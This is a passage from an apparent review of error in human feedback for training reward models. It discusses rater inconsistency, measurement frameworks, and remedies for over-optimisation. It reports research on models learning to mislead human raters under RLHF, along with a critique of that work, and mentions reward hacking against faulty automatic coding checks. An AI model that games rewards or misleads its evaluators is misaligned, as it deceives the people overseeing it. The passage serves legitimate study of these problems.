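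The figures may not be right. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit, and could account for a significant part of the findings. They corrected one of the experiments and found no evidence for the original claims. They do not question the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people. The bound on loss shows why that incentive exists, but the size of the effect in ordinary training remains uncertain.

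### Bias and noise in the ratings themselves

Researchers can also study rater error without training a model, by checking whether raters contradict themselves. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this with two public datasets in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. One rater scored the same exchange, a "Hello" and a standard greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Across pairs of prompts with the same meaning, 16.7 per cent of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

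Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average, which suggests that such contradictions are not pure noise. Removing these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who rates every dangerous request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Removing raters at random would also change some close verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering raters leads to better reward models.

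Consistency checks also miss differences in how raters interpret a criterion. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, each can rate consistently while measuring something different.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) treats labelling as a measurement process and divides the error into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue. Averaging repeated ratings from one person reduces only the situational noise, while averaging across people also reduces the effect of individual tendencies, provided that these offset one another. Neither method removes the error on an item that everyone misjudges in the same way.

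Chew and colleagues tested the framework on 500 items. For each item, four annotators judged whether one statement follows from another. The main source of error depended on how the researchers defined the truth, Y*. When they defined it as the consensus, the error varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74) than between annotators (0.30). When they defined it as what each annotator still endorsed two months later, almost all the variation was between annotators (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items).

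Four annotators are too few to measure differences between people precisely, and the task did not involve preferences. The consensus definition also counts any mistake that most annotators share as correct. This matters for reward models because if all raters favour long answers to the same degree, analysing their disagreements will not reveal this bias.

### Weighing the remedies

Using better-informed raters is the most direct way to reduce b(x). More time, expert knowledge or fact-checking tools could help. The evidence from Wen and colleagues is discouraging but weak. In their study, people judged similar arguments without a time limit, and approval of wrong answers still rose by 24 points, although the bugs may explain this. Careful judgments are also too expensive to collect for every comparison, but developers could collect them for a random sample, as researchers do with machine-labelled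 text. The sample should include answers from the trained model, because raters' errors on those answers may differ from their errors on the original ones.

Collecting several kinds of feedback helps if their errors have different causes. Ghafouri and colleagues cite experiments in which people chose A over B but gave B the higher numerical rating. Such a conflict shows that there is a problem, but not which measure is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes another remedy, combining several reward models. If the models disagree about an answer, its score is uncertain and the developer can avoid relying on it. But models trained on ratings from the same people will share those raters' length bias, so comparing the models won't reveal it.

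Collecting new choices during training has a similar limit. It gives the reward model examples of the answers the language model now writes, which should reduce form and estimation error on those answers, but the bias remains if the new raters also favour long answers. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining k times adds an amount proportional to log k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports diminishing gains.

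Automatic checks avoid human bias where a program can verify the result, but they introduce their own errors, as the faulty coding tests showed. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the training reward was a poor automatic check. No existing program can replace human judgment of harmfulness or the quality of a story.

Explicit models of rater error work best when developers can measure the error separately. If they know that 10 per cent of choices are slips, they can replace s with 0.1 + 0.8s and recover the true differences. They can also estimate the effect of presentation order from a randomised experiment and subtract it. Length is harder to correct for because its effect can combine bias with what people want. If 0.2 of the 0.5 effect reflects what people want and 0.3 is bias, subtracting all of it produces a reward model that unfairly favours short answers. In the 2024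 study of direct training methods, a correction for length did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse. Many datasets also lack reliable rater identifiers, so developers cannot estimate each rater's error separately.

Stopping optimisation early limits the damage from every kind of error, even if the developer doesn't know which kind is present. Gao and colleagues found that a KL divergence penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and did not improve the gold score at a given divergence. The learned reward can keep rising after the true reward has begun to fall, so developers need another measure to decide when to stop, such as careful judgments of answers sampled at several stages of training.
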